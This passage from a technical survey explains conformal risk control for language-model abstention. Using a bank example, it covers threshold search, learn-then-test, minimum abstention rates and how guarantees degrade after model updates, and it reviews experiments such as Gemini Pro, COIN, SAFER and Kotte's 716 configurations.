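3. If the bound is below α, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Repeat until the range has shrunk to a single score, and report the last threshold along with its bound.

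With m calibration questions, the search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, which is 10 for the bank's 1,000. Each step computes a bound that could be too low, so each bound uses a failure probability of δ/10. The chance that at least one of the ten is too low is at most ten times δ/10, or δ. The guarantee applies to the reported bound, which can exceed the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound may be far from the target if the score ranks answers badly, so a user has to check the bound before relying on the threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same procedure to decide when to trust a molecule identified from its mass spectrum.

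The proof's weak point is that it bounds the chance of error at each step as if that step's threshold had been fixed in advance. The thresholds are actually scores from the calibration set, and each one after the first depends on whether the earlier ones passed. Over ten steps the search could end at almost any of the 1,000 scores, and a correction for ten thresholds doesn't obviously cover them all. This may matter little in practice, since the error rate on fresh images stayed below the reported bound in all six runs on CIFAR-10, with targets from 1% to 6%. But six runs are too few to confirm a failure probability as low as the 0.1% used there.

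*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses a formal proof checker to decide which mathematical answers to accept, avoids the difficulty in two ways. The first is to fix a list of candidate thresholds beforehand and divide δ by the length of the list (a Bonferroni correction). The second is to choose a threshold on one labelled set and test only that threshold, at the full δ, on another. If the bank splits its 1,000 questions in half, the second half contains about 350 answers, and at most 11 of them are allowed to be wrong. This limit of 3.1% is close to the 3.0% (21 of 700) that the binary search would allow with all the data.

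### Learn-then-test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, test, for each candidate λ, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α, and certify λ if the data reject it. With n answers at λ, of which k are wrong, the p-value for selective risk is

p = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k ),

the chance of so few errors if the true selective risk were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

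The method then needs a rule for combining the tests that keeps the chance of certifying even one unsafe threshold at or below δ. The Bonferroni correction is one such rule, but fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The bank orders the candidates before looking at the calibration results, for instance from the highest threshold to the lowest. It then tests each candidate in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every candidate that passed.

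As in the proof for joint risk, an error matters at only one candidate, so testing many needs no correction:

1. Among the candidates, let λ† be the first in the order whose true risk exceeds α. Nobody knows which one it is, but the order and the population determine it, so it does not depend on the calibration set.
2. All other unsafe candidates come after λ†. The bank can reach them only if λ† passes its test.
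3. Certifying any unsafe candidate therefore requires λ† to pass, which happens with probability at most δ.

The argument holds no matter how many times the risk rises and falls. Kotte (2026) writes out the argument for language models in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* and makes the same observation.

The table shows how many errors each approach allows at α = 5% and δ = 10%.

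| Questions answered | Fixed-sequence testing (each test at 10%) | Binary search over 1,000 scores (1%) | Bonferroni, 100 candidates (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 300 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 500 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| 700 | 27 | 21 | 18 |

The guarantee covers all certified thresholds at once, so the bank can choose among them however it likes, even by using the same calibration data. It would normally take the one with the highest answer rate.

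Because the scan stops at the first failure, an unlucky result at the first threshold prevents it from certifying any later one. Suppose the bank's calibration set has the counts in the first such table above, with 8 errors in 100 answers at λ = 0.9. Only 1 error is allowed there, so a scan from the top stops at once and certifies nothing, although the selective risk at 0.7 is 3%. A scan that started at 0.7 would have certified that threshold, with 15 errors against an allowance of 18, and then stopped at 0.6. A Bonferroni correction over the four thresholds would also have certified 0.7, though narrowly.

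Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing δ among them. With two starting points, 0.9 and 0.7, each test runs at 5%, and 0.7 still passes because its 15 errors are within the 16 allowed at that level. They also describe a more general scheme in which the share of δ for each threshold that passes is redistributed to its neighbours. When no natural order exists, the bank can learn one from separate labelled data. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing certified much more than Bonferroni did, so the risk of an unlucky start like the one in the example is worth planning for but doesn't rule out the method.

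### What happens when the search is careless

Both safeguards, the correction and the early stop, reduce the number of answers. To avoid this, the bank could drop them, scan all the observed scores and take the lowest threshold whose error rate, with a small margin, meets the target. An earlier method called Linear Expectation Constraints does this, and the guarantee claimed for it is marginal. On average over calibration sets, the expected number of wrong answers divided by the expected number of answers should be at most α. The method takes the lowest threshold at which k + 1 ≤ α·n, where k is again the number of errors among n answers. This rule resembles conformal risk control, except that n counts only the questions answered.

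Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a population for which the promise fails. The target is 20% and the calibration set has 25 questions. In order of confidence, the population looks like this:

| Questions, most confident first | Model's answers | Selective risk if the system answers everything down to here |
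|---|---|---|
| First 10% | all right | 0% |
| Next 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| Next 40% | all right | 16.7% |
| Last 40% | all wrong | 50% |

The selective risk is at most 20% when the system answers up to 12.5% of questions or between 50% and 62.5% of them, and any other threshold is unsafe. If a sample of 25 happens to contain no question from the second group, the model looks better than it is, and the rule lowers the threshold until it lets in an error from the last group. Other samples make the model look worse than it is and cause needless abstention, but the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out.

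Wang and colleagues calculated the error rate exactly by adding up the results for all 3,276 ways 25 questions can fall into the four groups. It was 20.8% among the answers, above the guaranteed limit of 20%. The system answered 26% of questions on average and abstained on every question for more than half of the calibration sets.

This example refutes the published theorem, which was stated for all exchangeable data. The excess of 0.8 percentage points would not trouble many users, and the population is an artificial one that Wang and colleagues chose after looking through 33 combinations of population and sample size. The proof fails because it treats the calibration questions and the new question as interchangeable even after the calibration questions alone have determined the threshold. Conformal risk control relies on monotonicity to avoid this problem, but selective risk is not monotone.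 On question-answering benchmarks, the same rule's observed error rate exceeded its target in 21 of 60 settings, though only four of those excesses were clearly larger than the variation between random splits.

Their repair first certifies a safe threshold on separate data. It may then use the calibration set to lower that threshold, but only by a number of ranks that depends on how far the certified risk is below the target. In the counterexample that number is zero, so the system answers only the safest 10% of questions.

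Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show roughly how often careless threshold selection fails on real data. They studied models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a message, and limited the share of harmful items among those allowed, which has the same form as selective risk. One simple policy treated the score as a probability, and another took the best threshold whose error rate on the calibration set met the target, with no margin. These policies exceeded the target on test data in roughly half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for fixed-sequence testing at δ = 10%. The comparison is a little rough, because a test set is a sample and its error rate can exceed the target even when the true risk is below it.

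The mistake is easy to make. Kotte reports that an earlier version of his code searched the full grid of thresholds without stopping at the first failure, and he corrected it before producing his published results.

### The fewest answers that can support a guarantee

Even a perfect record needs a certain length. If all n answers at a threshold are right, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, and the threshold passes only if this is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives

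n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the right-hand side is 44.9, so the bank needs at least 45 answered questions with no errors. A single error raises the minimum to 77. For α = 1%, the bank needs at least 230 answered questions with no errors.

A better bound would not help much here. If the true selective risk were just above 5%, 44 answers would contain no errors about 10.5% of the time. A rule that accepted 44 error-free answers as sufficient would therefore be wrong more often than δ allows.

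The count includes only questions that the system answers, so at an answer rate of 5%, the bank would have to label about 900 questions to get 45 answers. Correcting for 100 candidates also raises the minimum, because it replaces δ with δ/100. The bank then needs 135 error-free answers, so the Bonferroni column above has no allowance for 100 answers.

This limit matters most for a scan from the top, which starts where there are the fewest answers. Kotte starts his scan at the highest threshold with at least 20 answers. But with his version of Hoeffding's bound and α = δ = 10%, no threshold with fewer than 150 answers can pass, even if every answer is right. A scan that starts with 20 to 149 answers therefore ends at its first step. The bank should use separate data to pick a starting threshold that will produce enough answers.

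### How much any system must abstain

The model's error rate sets the other limit, which more calibration data can't remove. Suppose a model would get 240 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all, and the target for selective risk is 10%. A perfect confidence score would rank all 760 right answers above all the wrong ones. Even then, the system could give only about 844 answers before more than 10% of them were wrong, so it would have to decline the other 156 questions, or 15.6%.

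Kotte's Proposition 3 states this in general. Let a be the answer rate. The wrong answers that the system gives make up at most αa of all questions, and the wrong answers that it withholds make up at most 1 − a, since it withholds only that many answers of any kind. Together they account for the base error rate, so

μ ≤ αa + (1 − a).

Rearranging gives a lower limit on the abstention rate:

1 − a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

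When μ exceeds α, every rule that keeps its selective risk at or below α must abstain at least this often, whatever its score or confidence bound. Kotte's example, with μ = 24% and α = 10%, is a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family has μ = 42% on this task and must abstain on at least 35.6% of inputs. For joint risk the minimum is slightly lower, at μ − α, because the system only has to withhold enough wrong answers, regardless of how many answers remain.

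Kotte calls the inequality elementary and credits the best rule for a known population to earlier theory of the reject option by Chow, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, and by Franc and colleagues in 2023. He claims a sharper version for graded losses as his own. If no answer can have a loss above some maximum M, then M replaces the 1 in the denominator, and the system must abstain more. This made no difference in his data, because the maximum was 1 on every task except one, where the model's average loss was already below the target.

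The bank can estimate the limit before calibrating, because only μ is unknown, but the estimate has sampling error. With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 10%, Kotte's correction for μ = 24% and α = 10% is about 4.3 percentage points, so the true minimum might be as low as 11.3%.

The better a system's score ranks its answers, the closer the system can get to the minimum abstention rate. The bank's model has a base error rate of 20%, and with a target of 5% it must abstain on at least 15.8% of questions. At λ = 0.6 it meets the target exactly but abstains on 30%, and 135 of the 300 answers it withholds per 1,000 questions are right. A better score could recover many of those correct answers. With a score unrelated to correctness, the model could meet the target only by answering nothing.

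## Theory: what is left of the guarantee when the model changes

The guarantee limits R(λ̂), the risk at the threshold that the bank chose by calibration. This risk depends on the customers' questions, the threshold, and the function that turns a question into an answer and a confidence score. Bates and colleagues fit that function before calibration and hold it fixed afterward, but a model update replaces it. The theorem bounds R_old(λ̂), the risk of the version that the bank calibrated, and remains true after the update. However, customers now face R_new(λ̂), the risk of the version now running, even if they ask the same questions as before.

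For the joint risk, each model version has its own lowest safe threshold, λ_old or λ_new, at which its risk just meets the target. Calibration on the old version puts λ̂ at or above λ_old with probability at least 1 − δ. The kept threshold λ̂ is safe for the new version only if it is at or above λ_new, and the proof does not establish this because the old calibration data contain no information about λ_new.

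More calibration data lets the bank answer more questions but leaves less room for the model to change. The bank can choose a threshold closer to λ_old, so λ_new can exceed λ_old by less before the risk passes α. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the mean risk at the chosen threshold is 4.1% after calibration on 1,000 questions and 4.7% after calibration on 10,000.

### A lost guarantee and a missed target

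Changing the serving settings alone can void the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) keep the weights and the distribution of questions fixed and vary only the numerical precision and the temperature. They prove that the guarantee of conformal prediction does not, in general, carry over from one combination of settings to another. The standard proof requires calibration scores and later scores to be exchangeable, and they cannot be if their distributions differ.

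They also give an example in which set coverage drops to zero. In their convention, a high score means that a label fits badly, and the prediction set contains every label with a score at or below the threshold. Suppose the right label scores 0 on every calibration question and 1 on every later question. If there are enough calibration questions for a finite threshold, calibration sets it at 0, so no later set contains the right label.

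Changing a setting such as temperature can move a score without changing the model's preferred answer. Suppose the model gives a question's two options probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.65, the bank would have withheld the answer before the change and would show it now.

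The new version may still meet the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser stress that a mismatch in settings can lower set coverage, raise it or barely affect it. In *EmoRouter* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, thresholds carried unchanged to other models generally performed about as well as freshly calibrated ones, although the study measured a classification score, not a risk. After an update, then, the bank does not know the risk of its threshold. To learn more, it needs either labels or an assumption about how the two versions differ.

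### Which questions change the risk

At a given threshold, each version does one of three things with a question: it gives a right answer, gives a wrong answer or abstains. Questions that both versions answer wrongly contribute equally to both joint risks and cancel in the difference, so

R_new(λ̂) − R_old(λ̂) = P( only the new version gives a wrong answer ) − P( only the old version gives a wrong answer ).

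On the questions that only the new version answers wrongly, the old version either abstained or answered correctly. The identity holds for any two versions and any distribution of questions, as long as the distribution is the same for both versions.

Suppose the bank calibrated its threshold for a selective risk of at most 5%. If they answered every question, the old version would get 70% right and the new version 80%. The table shows invented results for both versions on the same 1,000 questions, with the threshold unchanged.

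| | New version right | New version wrong | New version abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 560 | 6 | 10 | 576 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 | 24 |
| Old version abstains | 193 | 70 | 137 | 400 |
| Total | 765 | 85 | 150 | 1,000 |

The old version answers 600 questions and gets 24 of them wrong, a selective risk of 4%. The new version answers 850 and gets 85 wrong, a selective risk of 10%, twice the target. The joint risk rises from 2.4% to 8.5%. By the identity, the increase is (70 + 6) − (12 + 3) = 61 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

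Most of the increase comes from the 70 former abstentions. The other 6 are negative flips on questions that both versions answer, so a bank that monitored only those would miss the rest. The 70 may include no negative flips, because the old model would have been wrong on 276 of the 400 questions it abstained on, and the new version may be repeating some of those mistakes with higher scores. An update could therefore correct some wrong answers, make no right answers wrong, and still miss the target.

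The new version is still a better model, and it gives customers 189 more right answers. But the selective risk rose above 5% because the 250 additional answers brought 61 additional errors, an error rate of 24%. If the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, recalibration would find a higher threshold that brings the risk back under 5%.

In the simplest case, an update leaves every answer unchanged and raises every score by 0.1. Keeping the threshold at 0.6 then has the same effect as lowering it to 0.5 on the old version. The update changes neither accuracy nor how well the scores rank answers, so a benchmark that reports only those two would show no difference between the versions.

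### When the scores fall instead

Suppose instead that the new version is again 80% accurate but gives lower scores, so that only 50 of 1,000 questions clear the threshold and one of those answers is wrong. The joint risk is 0.1% and the selective risk is 2%, both well below 5%. But the bank's clerks now receive the other 950 questions, 751 of which the model would have answered correctly. The bank therefore has to monitor the answer rate as well as the risk.

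If the answers stay the same, lower scores cannot raise the joint risk, because they only cause more abstention. But they can raise the selective risk. In the population described earlier, the selective risk was 5% at a threshold of 0.6 and 8% at 0.9. If every score dropped by 0.3 and the threshold stayed at 0.6, the selective risk would rise from 5% to 8%.

### How far the risk can drift

If the bank knew how much the model had changed, it might be able to bound how much the guarantee weakens. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) derive such bounds for models that are fine-tuned repeatedly. Their bounds are for set coverage on tasks with a fixed list of labels. A label's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q.

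Let F(t) be the share of questions on which the right label scores at most t. Set coverage at threshold q is then F(q). Their Lemma 1 states that

| F_old(q) − F_new(q) | ≤ the largest value of | F_old(t) − F_new(t) | over all t.

The bound holds because the gap at any one point cannot exceed the largest gap. If set coverage was 90% before the update and the largest gap is 25 percentage points, set coverage afterwards is at least 65%. In the experiments, the largest gap predicted the loss of set coverage much better than the change in accuracy did.

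The lemma also applies to the joint risk if we assign each question the model gets wrong its confidence score, and each question it gets right a value below every threshold. The joint risk at λ is then the share of questions with a value of at least λ, so it changes by at most the largest gap between the two distributions of these values.

Shihab and colleagues then bound the effect of a new model separately from the effect of new questions, using the new model on the old questions as an intermediate case.

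1. **The model term.** Assume that no score changes by more than L times the distance d between the old and new weights. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change as the weights change. Only questions whose right label scored within L·d of the threshold can then cross it. If the scores are never packed more densely than M per unit, the share that crosses is at most M·L·d.
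2. **The data term.** With the model fixed, set coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of questions and answers. This distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

Together they give Corollary 5 of the paper:

(1 − α) − F_new(q) ≤ M·L·d + TV.

For example, suppose no score moves by more than 0.02 and no interval of width 0.01 contains more than 2% of the scores, so M = 2. The model term is then at most 4 percentage points. Suppose also that 3% of the questions now concern a new tax rule and the rest follow the old distribution. The data term is then at most 3 points, so set coverage that was designed to be 90% is still at least 83%. If the questions have not changed, only the model term remains.

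The model term needs an addition before it can cover abstention. When a right answer becomes a wrong one, the question's value jumps from below every threshold up to its confidence score, however little the weights have moved. If no confidence score rises by more than η, then

R_new(λ) ≤ R_old(λ − η) + P( negative flip ).

To see why, take a question that the new version answers wrongly with a score of at least λ. Either the old version answered it correctly, which makes it a negative flip, or the old version also answered it wrongly, with a score of at least λ − η.

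### Whether anyone can know the Lipschitz constant

The bank needs L to calculate the model term. The assumption requires a single value of L that works for every question and every label, including labels to which the model assigns almost no probability. This is hard to satisfy with a logarithmic score, because a drop in probability from 99% to 98% changes the score by 0.01, while a drop of almost the same size, from 1% to 0.01%, changes it by 4.6.

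Results for a closely related constant are discouraging. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited how much a language model's output can change when its input changes. The exact constant is hard to compute, so they bounded it by multiplying and adding bounds for the model's components. They also had to modify self-attention, which lets each token draw on the others, because the standard form has no finite constant over all inputs. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

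Those bounds concern changes in the input, whereas an update changes the weights. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the two are closely linked, because a change to early-layer weights reaches the output only through the later layers, which may amplify it. A bound for weight changes is therefore likely to grow in the same way. Set coverage cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so a model term with a constant anywhere near 10²⁶⁴ is uninformative.

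Real updates may move the scores far less than a huge bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model was operating far from its worst case. The decomposition helps explain why set coverage drifts, but the bank can't compute a safe margin from it. Lemma 1 does not need L, but estimating the largest gap requires labelled questions scored by the new version, and a bank that had those could measure the risk at the kept threshold directly.

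### When a new version inherits the guarantee

If the new version's joint risk at λ_old is at most α, the kept threshold λ̂ carries the same joint-risk guarantee as before, with the same δ. Calibration puts λ̂ at or above λ_old with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, R_new(λ̂) ≤ R_new(λ_old) ≤ α, because the new version's joint risk never rises with λ. The bank does not know λ_old, so it can't check this condition directly, but it can look for other circumstances that keep the joint risk at or below α.

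**The new model rarely errs.** If the new version's base error rate is at most α, its joint risk is at most α at every threshold, though the bank still needs some labels to estimate that rate. The selective risk can still exceed α. With a base error rate of 4% and 100 answers per 1,000 questions, all 40 errors could be among the 100 answers, which would make the selective risk 40%.

**Customers see almost the same answers.** Let D be the share of questions that the new version answers although the old version abstained or gave a different answer. On every other question that the new version answers, the old version gave the same answer, so a wrong answer now was also a wrong answer before. Therefore

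R_new(λ̂) ≤ R_old(λ̂) + D.

The bank can estimate D without labels by running both versions on the same recent questions and allowing for sampling error. If a change in numerical precision affects 8 questions in 1,000 in this way, the joint risk rises by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a bank that had calibrated for 4.2% would still meet a 5% target. The bound is useless for larger updates. In the two-version example, D is at least 28.1%, so the bound is at least 30.5%, which is higher than the new model's base error rate of 20%.

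The bank could also make D zero by showing the new version's answer only when the old version would have given the same one, so the joint risk can't rise. But the bank would have to keep running the old version, and it would lose the correct answers that only the new version would have given.

**The bank calibrated for the new version in advance.** Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that if a user calibrates a threshold for each of several serving settings and uses the most cautious one, set coverage meets its target in all of them. The same reasoning works for the joint risk, because raising a version's threshold above its own calibrated value can't increase its joint risk. It fails for the selective risk, which can rise with the threshold. The method suits a server that switches between known settings, but it can't include a successor model that doesn't exist yet.

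A threshold can carry over to a new model version if that version's scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose at least 95% of answers with a score of 0.95 are right, and likewise for every higher score. A threshold of 0.95 then keeps the selective risk at or below 5% for any version with this property. Few scores have it. Kotte found average confidence between 74% and 97% on tasks where the average loss, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 3% to 80%. An update could also destroy the property, and checking it again would require labels.

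### Matching the old answer rate

Since labels are expensive, the bank might try to reset the threshold without them. The old version answered 60% of questions, so the bank could raise the threshold until the new version also answers 60%. This needs only the new version's scores on recent questions.

The method works when an update changes the scale of the scores but not the answers or their ranking. If every score rises by 0.1, matching the answer rate raises the threshold by 0.1, so the system answers the same questions as before and both risks are unchanged.

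It fails when the ranking changes. Suppose two possible updates, A and B, produce the same scores on the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 200 questions wrong, and with either update, 600 of the 1,000 clear the new threshold.

| | Wrong among the 600 answered | Wrong among the 400 withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 24 | 176 | 4% |
| Update B | 120 | 80 | 20% |

Under update B, the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right. The bank sees identical scores and answer rates under both updates, so it cannot use any rule based on those numbers to distinguish a safe update from a dangerous one. Even knowing that the new model is 80% accurate would not help. The ranking did get worse for one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained further, so this could happen in practice.

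Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proves a general limit of this kind for a user who has labelled data from an old setting, such as a previous sensor, but only unlabelled inputs from the new one. If a method guarantees set coverage of 1 − α whatever the relation between the new inputs and their labels, its prediction sets must, in the worst case, contain an average of at least (1 − α)K of the K possible labels. To prove this, Doula considers the case where the right label is drawn uniformly at random from the K, independently of the input, which the user can't rule out from unlabelled inputs. A set of m labels then contains the right one with probability m/K, so coverage of 1 − α requires an average of at least (1 − α)K labels.

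Suppose an update reduced the model to guessing among four options. To meet a 5% error target, the sets would have to contain 3.8 labels on average, so a system that gives either one answer or the full set could answer at most 6.7% of questions. No one expects an update to do this, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how scores and correctness are related in the new version.

Doula proposes such an assumption. He measures how far the model's uncertainty has shifted, using a measure of uncertainty that can be computed without knowing the right labels, for instance one minus the model's highest label probability. He then assumes that the scores of the right labels have worsened by at most this shift plus a small allowance ε. If the measured shift plus a margin for sampling error is at most α, a suitably tightened threshold gives set coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. ε is zero if right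 labels fit worse as uncertainty rises and if, at equal uncertainty, they fit at least as well in the new setting as in the calibration data.

For the bank, the corresponding assumption is that at equal confidence, the new version is right at least as often as the old one. Update B violates this assumption, and the bank could find that out only by marking some of the new answers. Doula also used labels from the new setting to estimate ε in his experiments, and he acknowledges that shifts that don't show up in label-free signals are intrinsically hard to detect.

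## Experiments on abstention with one fixed model

If the model and the mix of questions stay the same, the risk at a calibrated threshold should stay within the limits proved above. Several groups have tested this on real language models. They usually run one model on questions with known answers, split the questions at random into a calibration set and a test set, choose a threshold on the calibration set, and count the errors on the test set.

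### Gemini Pro and agreement among samples

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran what were, to their knowledge, the first experiments with conformal abstention, using Google's Gemini Pro. They took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, where the model must use a list of sightings elsewhere to work out when a person could have visited a place. For each question they recorded the model's answer at temperature zero and drew ten more answers at a temperature of 0.9. Their most fine-grained score was the expected match count described earlier, the model's own estimate of how many of the ten agree with its answer. They kept a fifth of the questions for testing, calibrated on samples of the rest, and repeated each calibration ten times.

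The table gives their results for this score under conformal risk control, which provides a marginal guarantee on the joint risk. The calibration sets are the largest they used, with 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is the joint risk divided by the answer rate.

| Question set | Target α | Joint risk | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
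| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 88% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% | 67% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 89% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% | 35% | 20% |

The marginal guarantee held up well. Across both question sets, both targets, three scores and every calibration set size, the average joint risk exceeded the target in one of 126 combinations. That combination had only 20 calibration questions, and the excess was 0.4 percentage points.

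Halving the target lowered the answer rate by 21 percentage points on Temporal Sequences and by 54 points on TriviaQA. The remaining answers on Temporal Sequences were more reliable, but about a fifth of those on TriviaQA were still wrong, which is close to the model's base error rate there. The system therefore met its 10% target on TriviaQA by answering few questions, not by picking the ones the model was more likely to get right. The test set had only 200 questions, and the system made about 14 errors in 69 answers, so the true selective risk could easily be several points lower. But a perfect confidence score would have met the target by abstaining on about 10% of questions, and this system abstained on 65%.

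No score was best in every test. The log-probability of the answer did better on TriviaQA at the 10% target, where the system answered 46% of questions with a selective risk of about 14%. On Temporal Sequences, where answers can run to a paragraph, the system answered only 39% of questions with this score at the 5% target.

When the system used the plain match count, a whole number from 0 to 10, with 800 calibration questions, it abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% target. Even a threshold of 10, which requires all ten samples to agree with the answer, must therefore have let through wrong answers to at least a tenth of all questions, or about half of the model's errors.

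Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also report results for high-probability versions with δ = 5%, but some of these figures cannot come from the bounds as they define them. With ten calibration questions and no errors, their Hoeffding–Bentkus formula gives an upper confidence bound of 25.9%, so the system has to abstain on every question when the target is 10%. Yet they report that it answered 80% of the questions in Temporal Sequences. A second bound, based on relative entropy, should also have forced total abstention, but the reported answer rate is over 99%. The figures for a third bound, empirical Bernstein, look consistent with a cautious rule. At the 10% target, the system abstained on everything with 300 calibration questions or fewer, and with 3,200 it answered 71% at a joint risk of 4.1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the marginal guarantee but weak evidence for the high-probability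 one.

### Limiting the errors among the answers

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) limited the selective risk with a high-probability guarantee at δ = 5%. They compared two upper confidence bounds, the exact binomial and the simple Hoeffding. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Vicuna families. The questions were 10,956 multiple-choice items from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. The score was the entropy of the model's option probabilities for CommonsenseQA and semantic entropy for TriviaQA. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data into equal halves.

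For targets from 15% to 35%, the average selective risk on the test questions stayed below the target for all five models. It was just under the target with the exact binomial bound and further below with the Hoeffding bound. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it also stayed below the target when only a tenth of the questions were used for calibration.

They report "power", the share of the model's right answers that the system shows to the user, instead of the answer rate. With the same Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, power was 0.85 at a target of 15% and reached 1 at 19%. Conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate predictor of correctness, had a power of 0.49 at the 15% target.

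For the Vicuna model on CommonsenseQA at a target error rate of 25%, Wang, Duan and colleagues reported power of 0.92 with the Hoeffding bound and 0.79 with the exact binomial bound. This is surprising because the exact bound is never higher than the Hoeffding bound, so it should never lead to fewer answers. The gap arose because they counted power as zero in every split where the test error rate exceeded the target. With the exact bound, this must have happened in at least 13% of splits to produce the gap of 0.13.

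A rate of 13% is consistent with a δ of 5%, because the test half has as much sampling error as the calibration half. The exact bound keeps the calibration error rate about 1.64 standard errors below the target. The difference between the two halves' error rates has a standard error √2 times as large, so the same gap is only 1.16 standard errors of the difference. The test error rate therefore exceeds the target in about 12% of splits, even though the true risk does so in only 5%. Anyone who checks a threshold on a second sample of the same size can expect this many false alarms.

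The search for the threshold is less satisfactory. The formal rule counts a threshold as safe only if it and every stricter threshold pass. The strictest thresholds let through only a handful of answers, and at a target of 15%, a threshold that lets through fewer than 19 cannot pass even if every answer is correct. Applied literally, the rule would therefore never certify any threshold. The paper's overview diagram omits the condition and takes the most permissive threshold that passes, without correcting for testing many thresholds. This seems to do little harm with thousands of calibration questions, but the proof does not cover it.

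*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a lighter method for the same problem. Its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows, so a bank with 1,000 calibration questions can't count on it.

### Showing several answers instead of one

A system can also reduce its risk by offering the user several answers. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) first chooses how many answers to draw for each question, up to a fixed cap. It uses the exact binomial bound with δ = 5% to ensure that the draws include a right answer for all but a share α of questions. If drawing the maximum number of answers does not meet that target, the system abstains on every question rather than deciding question by question, so the study has no answer rate to report.

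The second stage removes the answers with the highest uncertainty. Conformal risk control sets the cut-off so that, when the sampled answers include a correct one, the filter removes all the correct answers at most a fraction β of the time, on average. A question can fail at either stage, so the limit on the overall failure rate is α + β − αβ.

Five open models stayed within these limits on average. On TriviaQA, with α = β = 5%, the limit was 9.75% and the share of sets with no right answer ranged from 7.7% to 8.9%. On CoQA, which has questions about a given passage, α was 25% and β was 5%, so the limit was 28.75%, and this share ranged from 23.5% to 27.6%. TRON, an earlier method tested for comparison, assumes in its calibration that enough draws will always produce a right answer. With one of the models, TRON's error rate on TriviaQA was over 6% against a target of 3%.

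Wang, Fan and Wang state the combined guarantee as a high-probability one, but the second stage has only a marginal guarantee. Their results on TriviaQA show the difference. With β = 40%, the limit was 43%, and one model averaged 42.3% with a spread of 2.1 points. If that spread is a standard deviation across splits and the results are roughly normal, about a third of the splits exceeded the limit, which is far more than 5%. Some of that is sampling error in the test set.

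These error rates are not comparable with those of a system that gives one answer. For the Llama model on TriviaQA with β = 10%, the filter cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. A bank customer who receives five or six answers still has to work out which one is right.

### Kotte's 716 configurations

Kotte asked how often a threshold with a guarantee exists. He ran six open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight data sets covering four tasks: extracting names from text, extracting fields into JSON (a structured data format), answering trivia questions and answering multiple-choice exam questions. He tried up to six confidence scores for each and set four targets between 5% and 20%. This gave 716 configurations, each a combination of model, data set, score and target. For each configuration, he used 60% of the data for calibration and counted it as certified if he found a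 threshold with a high-probability guarantee on the selective risk (δ = 10%).

For the question-answering tasks, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For the extraction tasks, the loss is 1 − F1, where F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracted. A 10% target on the extraction tasks therefore means an average loss of 0.1, and more than one output in ten can contain an error.

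He compared three bounds: Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and one based on betting, a relative of the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound.

| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Variance of loss below 0.1, of 88 | Variance 0.1 or more, of 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 | 72 | 8 |

The best bound certified only 11% of configurations, and nearly all of those had low variance. The only data set with an average variance below 0.1 was JSON extraction, where the average loss was 3.3%, low enough for the models to meet every target without abstaining.

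On the 51 configurations that all three bounds certified, the system abstained on 7.6% of test inputs with the Hoeffding bound, 6.9% with Bernstein and 6.2% with betting. A tighter bound therefore let the system answer slightly more inputs on easy tasks, but it did not make the hard tasks certifiable.

### Why the hard tasks failed

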